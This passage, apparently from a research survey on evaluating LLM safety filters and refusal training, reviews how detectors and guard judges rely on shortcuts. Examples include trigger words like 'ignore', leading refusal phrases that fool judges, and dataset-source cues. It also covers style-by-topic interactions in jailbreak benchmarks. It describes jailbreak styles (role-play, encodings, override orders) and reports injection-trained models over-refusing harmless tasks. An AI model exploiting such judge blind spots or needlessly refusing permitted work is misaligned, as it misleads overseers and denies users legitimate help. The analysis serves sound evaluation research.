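A rule based on topic words can do well on reworded attacks. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained a simple classifier on weighted counts of words and word pairs. They compared it with Latent Guard, which uses a language model's internal activations to detect harmful requests. They tested both on harmful and harmless requests that they had reworded, framed persuasively or wrapped as jailbreaks. For all 15 models, the classifier was better than the original Latent Guard at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. A good score on disguised requests can therefore reflect words that the disguise left in place.

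Harmless requests on the same topic make the task much harder. Mishra and colleagues cite Schwarz (2026), who found that detectors that read activations scored an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.69 on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that shared a topic. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

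Words can also give away the style of an attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. *InjecGuard* (2024) reports that filters for these attacks flagged harmless sentences because they contained the word "ignore". The paper introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain trigger words like "ignore". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a filter called Granite flagged 1.77% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while two other filters flagged none.

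Filters can also do fairly well on sensitive topics. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its filter wrongly flagged 4.80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which include questions about how to "kill" a computer process. But a filter that never flagged anything would wrongly flag 0% of the prompts in both sets, so these results mean little without the same filters' results on harmful prompts.

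### Cues from the source of a prompt

A grid with every harmless counterpart can still leave a shortcut if the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied this problem in classifiers that read a language model's activations and label prompts as malicious or benign. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, office emails and ordinary instructions.

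In standard cross-validation, prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test sets. Fomin compared this with holding out one dataset at a time, training on the rest and testing on the held-out one. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation but 0.912 on the held-out datasets, so the standard method overstated performance by 8.4 points. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

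After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. In these single-class datasets, anything that identifies the source also gives the label. For example, if all the emails are benign, a classifier can do well by recognizing the email format. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

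Fomin also examined the 50 features with the most weight in one version of the malicious-or-benign classifier. Fourteen of them lost at least half their weight, or changed direction, when a particular dataset was left out of training. Fomin calls these features shortcuts, and most of them depended on single-class datasets.

But single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap. The gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both labels, and removing the 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 point. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A missing dataset may also contain harder or less familiar attacks, and a drop for that reason would reflect a real limit on what the classifier had learned.

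In a grid, the same problem arises if a researcher takes harmful role-play from a jailbreak collection and harmless role-play from a collection of stories. A safer method starts with harmful and harmless requests of similar length and wording and rewrites both with the same templates and language model. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they applied their jailbreak tactics to both kinds of request.

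### Refusal phrases that mislead the judge

A model that gives harmful answers can still pass if the judge relies on a shortcut. Many experiments use a guard model, a classifier trained to recognize harmful prompts or responses, to decide whether an answer is safe. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined the data behind some of these guards. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". A guard can fit those examples by treating any refusal phrase as a sign of safety.

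To test for this, Feng and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" at the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. Before the insertion, WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, correctly classified 67.38% of the responses as harmful. At least one of three such sentences changed the verdict to unharmful for 37.72% of all the harmful responses, more than half of those it had classified correctly. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so for 0.71%.

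This matters for tests of refusal training because, as Kim and Kim found, the training answers usually contain a stock refusal phrase. A fine-tuned model might learn to produce the phrase and then carry out the request anyway. A guard that relies on refusal cues would count many of those answers as safe, so the unsafe-response rate would fall even though the model's behavior had not improved.

More varied training data may prevent this. Feng and colleagues tested two guards based on Aegis2, a dataset with 5,200 additional safe responses. Some of these explain the harm or offer other help instead of just refusing. Refusal phrases changed 5.57% and 4.93% of the two guards' verdicts, close to the 5.28% and 3.55% for control sentences. The guards differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the extra responses made the difference. The researchers also switched off small sets of internal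 components in seven other guards, which cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.39% to 3.44%.

### Is a style shortcut good enough for a filter?

A developer who wants to block attacks may not care why a filter works. If nearly everyone who sends Base64 to a chatbot wants something harmful, blocking Base64 stops few harmless requests, and it also covers harm topics that nobody thought to include in training. On this view, it is acceptable to refuse some harmless requests because they are written in an attack style.

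Lin, You and colleagues (2026) defend this kind of trade-off in *Reflect-Guard*. They trained Llama Guard 3 to write a short analysis of each prompt before giving its verdict, and the share of disguised harmful prompts it caught rose from 51.3% to 92.1%. The model also wrongly flagged 108 more harmless prompts than before, all written in the style of an attack, such as a story about a cybersecurity competition. They argue that a missed harmful prompt can lead to real harm, while a false alarm only causes an unnecessary refusal.

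How good a trade this is depends on how common harmful prompts are. The test had 754 harmful prompts and 945 harmless ones. Over the whole test, the share of harmful prompts caught rose by 20 percentage points, or about 150 prompts, so there were about 0.7 new false alarms for each additional catch. If a share *p* of all prompts is harmful, the number of new false alarms per additional catch is

(108 ÷ 945) × (1 − *p*) ÷ (0.20 × *p*).

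At *p* = 1%, this is about 57. The figure for ordinary use is probably lower, because fewer harmless prompts look like attacks than in this test. But the number of harmless prompts refused for each harmful one caught still rises as harmful prompts become rarer.

Refusing every prompt in an attack style also affects harmless requests more for some styles than for others. Few people need to send Base64 to a chatbot, but many have innocent reasons to ask for role-play. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) includes among its harmless examples a request for a quiz-show host who asks questions about cats and a "Do Anything Now" prompt that asks the chatbot to add up some figures.

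Shortcuts can also make a model worse at stopping attacks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models trained against prompt injection. Their harmless test prompts were 61 technical texts with phrases such as "override timeout settings", and their attacks avoided obvious trigger words. After one version of this training, StruQ, Llama-3-8B went from refusing none of the harmless texts to refusing 70.5%, and the share of attacks it refused fell from 82.7% to 37.4%.

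False refusals do more damage when a model works as an agent, since one refusal can stop a whole task. After training with another method, SecAlign, a Mistral model completed 1.0% of 97 harmless tasks, down from 50.5%. The damage is avoidable, since Meta's version of SecAlign led to almost no false refusals and hardly reduced the number of tasks completed.

A developer might reasonably accept a style shortcut for Base64 but not for role-play. Either shortcut would still make the result of a combination holdout misleading. A model that refuses a weapons request only because it comes from a story character may well answer the same request in a style it hasn't learned to refuse.

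## Which untrained cells can be predicted from the trained ones?

If attack style and harm topic affect the unsafe-response rate separately, a researcher can predict the rate in an untrained cell from the rates in trained cells. Whether this works depends on how the two effects combine and which trained cells are available.

### Adding effects in log-odds

Adding effects in percentage points can give impossible rates. If a style lowered the rate for one topic from 10% to 5%, the same five-point drop would take a topic that starts at 1% to −4%. Statisticians therefore usually add effects in log-odds, which can take any value and always convert back to a probability between 0% and 100%. The odds of an event are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The log-odds, written logit(*p*), are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds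 of 0, 10% has −2.20, and 1% has −4.60.

The additive model for a grid is

logit(*p*(*s*, *t*)) = μ + a(*s*) + b(*t*),

where *p*(*s*, *t*) is the unsafe-response rate for style *s* and topic *t*, μ is an overall level, a(*s*) is the effect of the style and b(*t*) is the effect of the topic. It has no term for the pair, so a style raises or lowers the log-odds by the same amount for every topic.

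Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of plain fraud requests, 10% of role-played fraud requests and 1% of plain weapons requests. Role-play raises the log-odds for fraud from −3.89 to −2.20, an increase of 1.69. The same increase for weapons gives −4.60 + 1.69, or about −2.9, which is a rate of 5.2%. If the measured rate for role-played weapons requests is 20%, the log-odds are −1.39, about 1.5 higher than predicted. This difference is the interaction. It means the odds of a harmful answer are about 4.5 times what the separate effects of role-play and topic would give (an odds ratio of 4.5).

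Whether attack style and harm topic interact depends on the scale used. Adding percentages instead of log-odds would predict 10 + 1 − 2 = 9% for the missing cell. If the measured rate were 9%, there would be no interaction in percentage points but an interaction of about 0.6 in log-odds.

The prediction of 5.2% is also very imprecise, because a rate of 1% in a cell of 200 prompts means only two harmful answers. The usual formula for sampling error gives the prediction a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 24%, so even a measured rate of 20% would not be clear evidence of an interaction.

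The result of a refusal experiment is also hard to interpret because the model has trained on three of these cells and not on the fourth. A rate of 20% in the fourth cell might mean that stories work unusually well for weapons requests, or that training lowered the rates in the three trained cells in ways that did not carry over. Giving the same prompts to a model trained on every cell would help separate these explanations.

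Red-teaming studies already use models of this kind. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) modeled the log-odds of jailbreak success using separate effects for attack strategy and harm scenario, with no term for particular pairs of the two. It also included an effect for each prompt, and these effects had a standard deviation of 1.92. This is larger than the interaction in the example, so a cell with only a few prompts could show a large apparent interaction by chance. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) also used log-odds, and let the effects of attack technique and harm category vary by language.

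### Cells as links between styles and topics

A graph can show which missing cells the additive model can predict. It has a dot for each style and each topic, and a link joins a style to a topic if training includes their cell. For the three-by-three grid, the graph has six dots and nine possible links, one for each cell.

| Trained cells | Pattern of links | What the additive model can predict |
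|---|---|---|
| All except role-played weapons | All six dots connected | The missing cell |
| The plain row and the fraud column (five cells) | All six dots connected | The other four cells |
| Plain and role-play with fraud and weapons, and encoded self-harm | Two separate blocks | None of the four missing cells |
| All except the role-play row | Role-play has no links | Differences between topics in the missing row, but not its level |

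A prediction follows a route along the links from the style to the topic. For role-played weapons, one route goes from role-play to fraud, from fraud to plain, and from plain to weapons. The researcher adds the log-odds of the first cell, subtracts those of the second and adds those of the third:

logit(role-play, fraud) − logit(plain, fraud) + logit(plain, weapons).

The effects of fraud and of the plain style each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves μ + a(role-play) + b(weapons), which is the prediction. Longer routes work the same way, with alternating signs. If all the dots are connected, every missing cell has such a route.

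When the dots fall into two blocks, no route connects them. In the third row of the table, the encoded style and self-harm appear only with each other. Raising the encoded effect by 1 and lowering the self-harm effect by 1 would leave the additive model's value for every trained cell unchanged. But the same change would raise its prediction for encoded fraud by 1 and lower its prediction for plain self-harm by 1, so the trained cells can't determine either prediction.

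All three styles and all three topics still occur in training, so this split has compositional support. Connectedness is therefore a stricter condition.

If training omits a whole row, such as role-play, the effect of that style can't be estimated from the trained cells. The additive model still implies that role-played weapons requests differ from role-played fraud requests by the same log-odds as their plain versions do, so measuring one role-play cell would be enough to predict the other two. Likewise, if training omits a whole column, the effect of that topic can't be estimated.

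Economists use the same diagram to separate workers' and firms' contributions to wages. A worker who changes jobs links two firms. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) explains that an analyst must find the connected blocks before estimating any effects. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) warns that even a connected diagram leaves the effects poorly determined in finite samples if the connections are weak. In a grid, a prediction made along a long route accumulates the sampling errors of every cell on it.

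Some patterns of cells can also be used to check the additive model. If a route through the cells returns to its starting point, forming a ring, the alternating sum around it cancels every style and topic effect, as *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) shows for workers and firms. Under the additive model this sum should be zero apart from sampling error, so a clear departure from zero means there is an interaction. The six training cells of the diagonal holdout form one ring. It gives two separate three-cell routes for predicting each missing cell, and the additive model fails if the two predictions clearly differ. The plain row and the fraud column together contain no ring, so the additive model fits those five cells perfectly whatever their rates are. They can be used to predict the rest of the grid, but not to check the additive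 model those predictions rely on.

### Compositional Risk Minimization

The calculation so far lets a researcher predict one rate from others already measured. Getting a trained system to handle the missing combination correctly is a separate problem. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compositional Risk Minimization* that one kind of classifier can do this, under the same connectedness condition.

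The running example is Waterbirds, a set of images labeled by type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). The training set includes every combination except waterbirds on land, but the classifier must recognize all four in the test.

They assume that the images follow an additive energy distribution. For an image *x* with bird type *y* and background *a*,

p(*x* | *y*, *a*) = exp(−E₁(*x*, *y*) − E₂(*x*, *a*)) ÷ Z(*y*, *a*).

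The energy E₁ is low when the image fits the bird type, and E₂ is low when it fits the background. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each energy can be a complicated function of the image, but neither can depend on both the bird type and the background. The formula suits images that must satisfy two descriptions at once, such as "contains a landbird" and "has water behind it".

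To say which combinations a classifier can reach, Mahajan and colleagues write each one as a list of zeros and ones. A waterbird is (1, 0), a landbird is (0, 1), a water background is (1, 0) and a land background is (0, 1), so a landbird on land is (0, 1, 0, 1). The discrete affine hull of the training combinations contains every combination whose list is a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that add up to 1. The weights can be negative. For waterbirds on land,

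(0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1).

The missing combination, waterbirds on land, equals landbirds on land minus landbirds on water plus waterbirds on water, so it is in the hull. The signs are the same as in the three-cell route for role-played weapons.

By their Theorem 1, if the true and learned distributions both have the additive energy form and agree on every training combination, they also agree on every combination in the hull. Agreement on a training combination means that the true and learned energies differ there by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the image. The total energy of a missing combination in the hull is a weighted sum of the training energies, with the weights from the hull, so its true and learned values also differ by at most a constant. Both distributions must add up to one, so the constant cancels.

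Mahajan and colleagues also show that, in a grid, the hull contains every pairing of styles and topics within each connected block and nothing outside the blocks. The hull can cover a whole *d*-by-*d* grid with as few as 2*d* − 1 trained cells, such as one full row and one full column. For Rainbow Teaming's ten-by-ten grid, that is 19 of the hundred cells. If the trained cells are drawn at random, the number of draws that guarantees a given chance of covering the grid grows roughly as *d* log *d*, but the guarantee is loose for small grids. For a ten-by-ten grid, their formula gives about 172 draws for an even chance, which is more than the number of cells.

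No guarantee of this kind can extend beyond the hull. For a combination outside it, Mahajan and colleagues construct a model that matches every training combination exactly but is wrong about the missing one. They add a function of the image to one energy throughout a block and subtract the same function from the other energy, just as the encoded and self-harm effects could shift in opposite directions. They also prove the same prediction rule for any sum of separate effects, including the additive model in log-odds.

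### Does ordinary training find the missing combination?

If the training images include no waterbirds on land, an ordinary classifier that predicts bird and background together would give that combination a probability of zero. To avoid this, Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM) first trains a classifier with separate energies for the two labels and an adjustable offset for each training combination. It then calculates the offset for each missing combination from the training images, and treats all combinations as equally likely in the test.

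Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM on six data sets. For five, they removed one combination from the training and validation data, left the test set unchanged, and repeated this for every combination. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination a classifier handled worst, averaged over these repetitions. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the other seven methods, which include ordinary training.

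| Data set | Ordinary training, none missing | Ordinary training, one missing | Best alternative, one missing | CRM, none missing | CRM, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird, background) | 62.3% | 43.0% | 77.3% | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| CelebA (hair color, gender) | 52.0% | 39.0% | 67.8% | 89.0% | 81.8% |
| MetaShift (cat or dog, indoors or outdoors) | 63.0% | 60.5% | 68.2% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
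| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences, negation words) | 68.0% | 7.5% | 55.0% | 74.7% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments (toxicity, group mentioned) | 61.0% | 55.9% | 65.7% | 70.0% | 67.9% |

CRM had the highest average on all five, though its lead on Waterbirds is within the sampling error. On the sixth data set, NICO++, 23 of 360 combinations were missing from training. CRM scored 40.3% there and the best alternative scored 37.3%, each with a standard error of 4.3 points. The method's second step, calculating new offsets, clearly matters. Reusing the offsets from training lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 58.7% to 30.4% on MultiNLI.

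Even CRM often did worse when a combination was missing, and how much worse depended on which one. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 31.0% to 72.7% across the six possible omissions. All six leave the diagram connected, so the theorem does not distinguish among them. But the theorem assumes an exact fit to the training distribution and exactly additive energies, and neither assumption holds perfectly on real data.

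The theorem applies to classifiers of a given form, so it does not guarantee anything about a language model's refusals. Refusal training doesn't fit separate energies for style and topic, and it has no second step to correct for missing cells. Its nearest counterpart in the table is ordinary training, which used the same connected combinations as CRM and still fell to 7.5% on MultiNLI. Ordinary training can therefore fail to use the information in connected cells, even when that information is enough to determine the missing one.

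The comparison with waterbirds may make refusal training look worse than it is. If the training set has no waterbirds on land, every image with a land background shows a landbird, so the background predicts the label perfectly in training but misleads the model on the missing combination. In a grid of harmful requests, the model should refuse every request, so leaving out role-play requests about weapons doesn't teach it to answer either role-play requests or weapons requests.

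Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, come somewhat closer to ordinary training. They study kernel models, which respond to a new input according to its similarity to the training examples, and which can approximate neural networks under certain conditions. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. For a pair of parts seen in training, such a model's output is

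f₁(*s*) + f₂(*t*) + f₁₂(*s*, *t*),

which includes a value for the pair itself and can fit any training data. For an unseen pair there is no third term, so the model can only add the values of the two parts.

This explains how a model could do well in every trained cell and badly in a missing one. If training stores much of the refusal of role-played fraud in the term for that pair, the role-play term contributes less when the topic is weapons. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this failure a memorization leak. They also identify shortcut bias, a failure caused by misleading patterns in the training data. Their theory also described how several deep image networks behaved in their experiments.

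But their assumption about similarity fits a language model poorly. A role-played request for help with forgery is surely more similar to a role-played request about fraud than to one about self-harm, even if each topic has its own column.

### What changes if the effects multiply?

A style might not add the same log-odds to every topic. Crippa (2025), in *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models*, studies a simple alternative, again for workers and firms. The outcome for a pair is

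α + ψ + βαψ,

where α and ψ describe the two sides and β controls how strongly they affect each other. If β is zero, the model is additive.

When this formula is applied to log-odds, the values in the role-play row are a straight-line function of the values in the plain row. The additive model is the special case where the line has a slope of 1, so one topic measured in both styles is enough to determine the line. If the slope can vary, two topics must be measured in both styles, which gives a complete two-by-two block of cells. Crippa proves that such a block, together with connectedness, is enough to determine the whole model as long as the values in the block vary suitably.

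Suppose the plain and role-played rates for self-harm are 4% and 12%, and the other rates are as before. Role-play adds 1.69 to the log-odds for fraud but 1.19 for self-harm. The line through these two topics predicts 8.3% for role-played weapons, while the additive model predicts 5.2% using the increase for fraud or 3.2% using the increase for self-harm. The line gives a higher figure because role-play added more to the topic with the lower plain rate, and weapons has the lowest plain rate.

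Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, propose a multiplying model for refusals themselves. They divide a prompt into a goal, which is the specific task the user wants done, and a framing, which is how the prompt presents it. Each task *T* has a list of rewards r_T and a list of penalties b_T, covering *k* considerations. The framing *F* supplies a weight for each consideration, ω(*F*). The model's preference for complying with the prompt *X* is

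Π(*X*) = ω(*F*) · (r_T − b_T),

and it complies if Π exceeds a threshold *U*. The dot means that each net reward is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. A jailbreak leaves the goal's rewards and penalties alone and changes the weights until Π crosses the threshold.

In a small example with two considerations, usefulness and harm, the net rewards are 3 and −3 for a fraud request, and 3 and −6 for a weapons request. A plain request gives both considerations a weight of 1, and role-play cuts the weight on harm to a third.

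| | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| Role-play | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model refuses both plain requests and complies with both role-played ones. An additive prediction would add the increase of 2 for fraud to the −3 for plain weapons requests, giving −1 for role-played weapons, which is a refusal. The prediction fails because role-play reduces a larger penalty for weapons than for fraud. On this account, a disguise can matter most for the topics that a model refuses most firmly when asked plainly.

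The additive model is the version of this formula in which each attack style adds its own fixed amount for every goal and cannot change how much the goal's harm counts. The two models differ over whether a style can change that weight. Two results hint that it can. In Maple and colleagues' results, attacks narrowed the differences between hazards, and *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that disguises lowered a model's internal harmfulness score selectively for harmful requests.

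The number of trained cells needed to predict a new one depends on *k*, the number of considerations. Suppose each style has fixed weights, each topic has fixed net rewards, and the researcher could measure Π directly. With one consideration, a missing cell could be calculated from three others by multiplying and dividing. With two, predicting a missing cell in a three-by-three grid would generally require all eight others, so the six trained cells in the diagonal holdout would not be enough. With three, even eight cells would not determine the ninth. Crippa finds the same trade-off for workers and firms, where more flexible interactions require more observed pairs.

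Researchers can't measure Π directly because they see only whether the model complied. The formula gives a definite yes or no for each prompt, so deriving unsafe-response rates from it requires a further assumption about random variation. Farzam and colleagues use the formula to motivate a jailbreak detector and do not fit it to any model's refusals.

### GoalFrameBench and FrameShield

To build the detector, Farzam and colleagues needed prompts that varied the goal and the framing separately. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each jailbreak prompt from an existing collection in two ways, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. One framing, for example, presents the user as a trusted advisor to a desperate friend. In one prompt the friend is considering bribing a university official, and in another the friend wants software that disables antivirus protection. The researchers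 produced up to ten variants of each kind and included harmless goals. They also added the goals alone, as prompts without a framing. The resulting corpus, GoalFrameBench, contains 6,269 prompts, which form 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 that share a framing.

Farzam and colleagues then trained a small network, ReDAct, to divide a language model's internal activations into a goal part and a framing part. Training makes the goal parts of two prompts more similar when the prompts share a goal, and the framing parts more similar when they share a framing. The separation is incomplete. For Llama-3-8B, goal differences explained 37% of the variation in the goal part but also 18% in the framing part, where framing differences explained 22%.

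The researchers did not aim for complete separation, because many goals and framings don't combine into a sensible prompt. Any grid has this problem. If a rewriting model has to change the story to fit a weapons request, the style in the new cell differs slightly from the style in the trained one. The additive prediction could then fail even if the effects of style and topic do add.

FrameShield, the detector, learns from about 1,200 harmless prompts what a normal framing part looks like, and flags prompts that lie too far from it. One version reads the language model's last layer, and another reads whichever of the later layers best separates harmful from harmless prompts in a calibration set. On GoalFrameBench, the second version classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly across eight language models. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, classified between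 59% and 75% correctly.

Farzam and colleagues also tested FrameShield on unseen categories of goals. On average, the last-layer version hardly changed, from 73% to 72%, while the version with a chosen layer fell from 81% to 74%. The chosen-layer version fell most with Qwen2.5-7B, from 94% to 65%, and Vicuna-13B, from 81% to 59%, but improved with three models. Farzam and colleagues describe the gaps as relatively small in most cases, but the scores with Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-13B ended up not far above the 50% that guessing would score on a balanced test.

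This test held out harm categories from the detector's reference set, but its description doesn't mention retraining ReDAct without those categories. It also measured detection, so it doesn't show whether the language models themselves would refuse.

Farzam and colleagues expect FrameShield to work on new goals because it uses the framing and ignores the goal. This seems to conflict with the formula behind it, in which the same framing can push one goal over the threshold and leave another below it. A detector that uses only the framing can't distinguish these two cases.

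## Do attack style and harm topic interact in measured results?

A held-out combination can be harder than its style and topic suggest only if the two interact. Researchers have tested finished models with plain and disguised requests on many topics, and those results could reveal an interaction. If style and topic act separately, a disguise that works well for one topic should work about as well for the others.

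### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

The most detailed recent figures come from the benchmark that Maple and colleagues built for MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems. They selected 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven harm topics, which they call hazards. They gave each request to eight open-weight models, both in its plain form and as rewritten by published jailbreak attacks. They ran twelve attacks but excluded one from the analysis because of a limitation in their automatic judge.

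Models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the attacks, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that Maple and colleagues call the resilience gap. The unsafe response rate varied widely by kind of attack. It was 35.7% for role-play and templates, and 32.8% for wrappers and schemas, which ask for the answer in a fixed structure. The rates for encodings, direct orders to override the rules and small changes to the wording were between 12.0% and 14.9%.

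The table gives the results by hazard, with the change on both scales. The log-odds are calculated from the published rates.

| Hazard | Plain | Under attack | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 | +2.5 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 | +1.7 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 | +1.1 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 | +1.0 |
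| Sex-Related Crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 | +0.9 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 | +0.6 |
| Intellectual Property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 | +0.6 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 | +0.3 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 | +0.2 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 | +0.2 |
| Sexual Content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | −0.2 |

On average, then, the effect of the attacks varied by hazard on both scales. The odds of an unsafe response rose more than twelvefold for Violent Crimes and fell by about a sixth for Sexual Content. The attacks also narrowed the range of rates across hazards from almost 19 points to 8. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models no longer recognize a request once an attack has disguised it, so refusals can fall furthest for the hazards that models refuse most reliably in plain form.

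### How firm are the differences between hazards?

Each hazard has only 192 plain answers (24 requests to eight models), so the 1.56% for Violent Crimes is three unsafe answers. Two more unsafe answers would have reduced the change in log-odds from 2.5 to 2.0. If we treat all the answers as independent, the 95% interval for the change is roughly 1.4 to 3.7 for Violent Crimes and −0.5 to 0.2 for Sexual Content. The two hazards therefore seem to differ, although the fall for Sexual Content could be chance. The real intervals are wider, because the eight models' answers to the same request tend to be similar.

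The way Maple and colleagues selected the requests adds some doubt. They screened about 12,000 candidates on twelve models and kept those that drew at least two unsafe responses, favoring the ones that most models had answered safely. Every Violent Crimes request had therefore drawn an unsafe response from at least 17% of the screening models, yet the plain rate in the final test was 1.56%. The two sets of models may have differed. But if the plain rate came out too low by chance, the rise under attack looks larger than it is.

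An earlier release of the benchmark ranks the hazards differently. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 models on 1,200 requests and found that the safety score fell under attack by a similar amount for eleven of twelve hazards, and by much less for the twelfth, Sexual Content. For Violent Crimes, unsafe responses rose from 24.82% to 44.15%, or by 0.9 in log-odds, which was below average. Hate had the largest rise, from 11.10% to 36.81%, or 1.5 in log-odds, but it is near the bottom of the table in the newer release.

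In both releases, the hazard with the lowest plain rate rose the most, and Sexual Content, which had the highest plain rate, changed the least or fell. Some of this is arithmetic, because any error in a plain rate produces an opposite error in the change. The releases used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. Their results do make it hard to treat the large rise for Violent Crimes as a fixed property of that topic. The results in *AILuminate Security* and its successor match other work only in showing that topics differ. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), for example, reports systematic differences between harm types among the 520 requests in AdvBench.

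### Could the judge have produced the interaction?

Maple and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels on 859 answers to attacks. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. The 37.9% rate can't hold throughout the benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least that share of responses for every hazard, even if every response was safe, and the highest rate in the table is 22.66%. On plain Violent Crimes requests, the judge is very unlikely to have flagged more than 1.56% of safe answers as unsafe.

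The judge may well make more mistakes on answers to attacks than on plain answers, and this could inflate the rise. Let *u* be the true share of unsafe answers, *m* the share of unsafe answers that the judge misses, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

*f* + (1 − *m* − *f*) × *u*.

Suppose that under attack *f* is 14% and *m* is 16.4%, and that the judge makes no mistakes on plain answers. The true rate under attack would then be 3.8% for Violent Crimes and 5.3% for Sexual Content, which are changes in log-odds of +0.9 and −1.5. The overall effect of the attacks would look very different, but the gap between these two changes would still be 2.4, compared with 2.7 in the published figures. Judge errors that are the same for every hazard could create most of the apparent rise, but in this example they explain little of the interaction.

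Errors that vary by hazard could explain more of it, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their errors may vary this way. The scoring rules also differ. For most hazards, an answer counts as unsafe if it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable or gives practical help. For Privacy and Sexual Content, only practical help counts. A story character who approves of violence might therefore make an answer unsafe without giving any useful instructions, but approval alone would not make a Sexual Content answer unsafe. Privacy and Sexual Content have two of the three smallest changes in the table. The third is Suicide & Self-Harm, which uses both tests, so the scoring rules are at most part of the explanation.

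The general problem is that the meaning of "unsafe" has to vary by topic. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that help with a harmful activity may need to be correct and practical to count as a successful jailbreak, whereas harassment can do harm as soon as the model writes it.

An interaction is also more sensitive to wrong labels than a single rate is, because it combines four rates and their errors. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that tested the components of role-play attacks separately and together. In prompts without a persona, adding both a scenario and a suffix had an effect 35 points larger than the sum of their separate effects. Depending on how the doubtful labels were counted, that difference could be anywhere from −10.2 to +64.4 points, so even its sign was uncertain. This interaction was between two components of an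 attack, but one between style and topic has the same weakness.

### Why some models did better under attack

Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark had negative resilience gaps, which means they gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. They were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, all in the benchmark's group of larger models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a positive gap of 3.3 points. The three smaller models averaged about 21 points, so the gaps of the five larger ones must average close to zero, and nearly all of the overall rise in unsafe responses under attack comes from the smaller three.

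Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps, but their results can't distinguish between them. A model may give a harmless answer because it doesn't understand the rewritten request. This could explain some of the low rates for encoded attacks, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo with Base64, but it is less plausible for large models than for small ones. The judge may also fail to decode an unsafe answer and mark it as safe.

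Alternatively, the model may refuse because it recognizes the form of the attack, which is the style shortcut again. Such a model would treat all topics alike under attack, even if it treated them differently in plain requests, so the spread between hazards would narrow much as it does in the table. Maple and colleagues say future work may test refusals triggered by the attack's form separately from those triggered by the hazard. For now, the interaction they measured could come from a model that weighs the topic differently inside a story, or from one that no longer uses the topic at all.

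### What averages hide

Maple and colleagues publish results for each hazard averaged over attacks, and for each attack category averaged over hazards. They do not publish results for each combination of the two because such detail could help attackers. For Indiscriminate Weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all models. Goel and colleagues calculated a score for every combination of hazard and attack tactic but also reported only the averages.

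Very different grids can have the same averages. Here are two invented ones:

| | Grid A: fraud | Grid A: weapons | Grid B: fraud | Grid B: weapons | Row average in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
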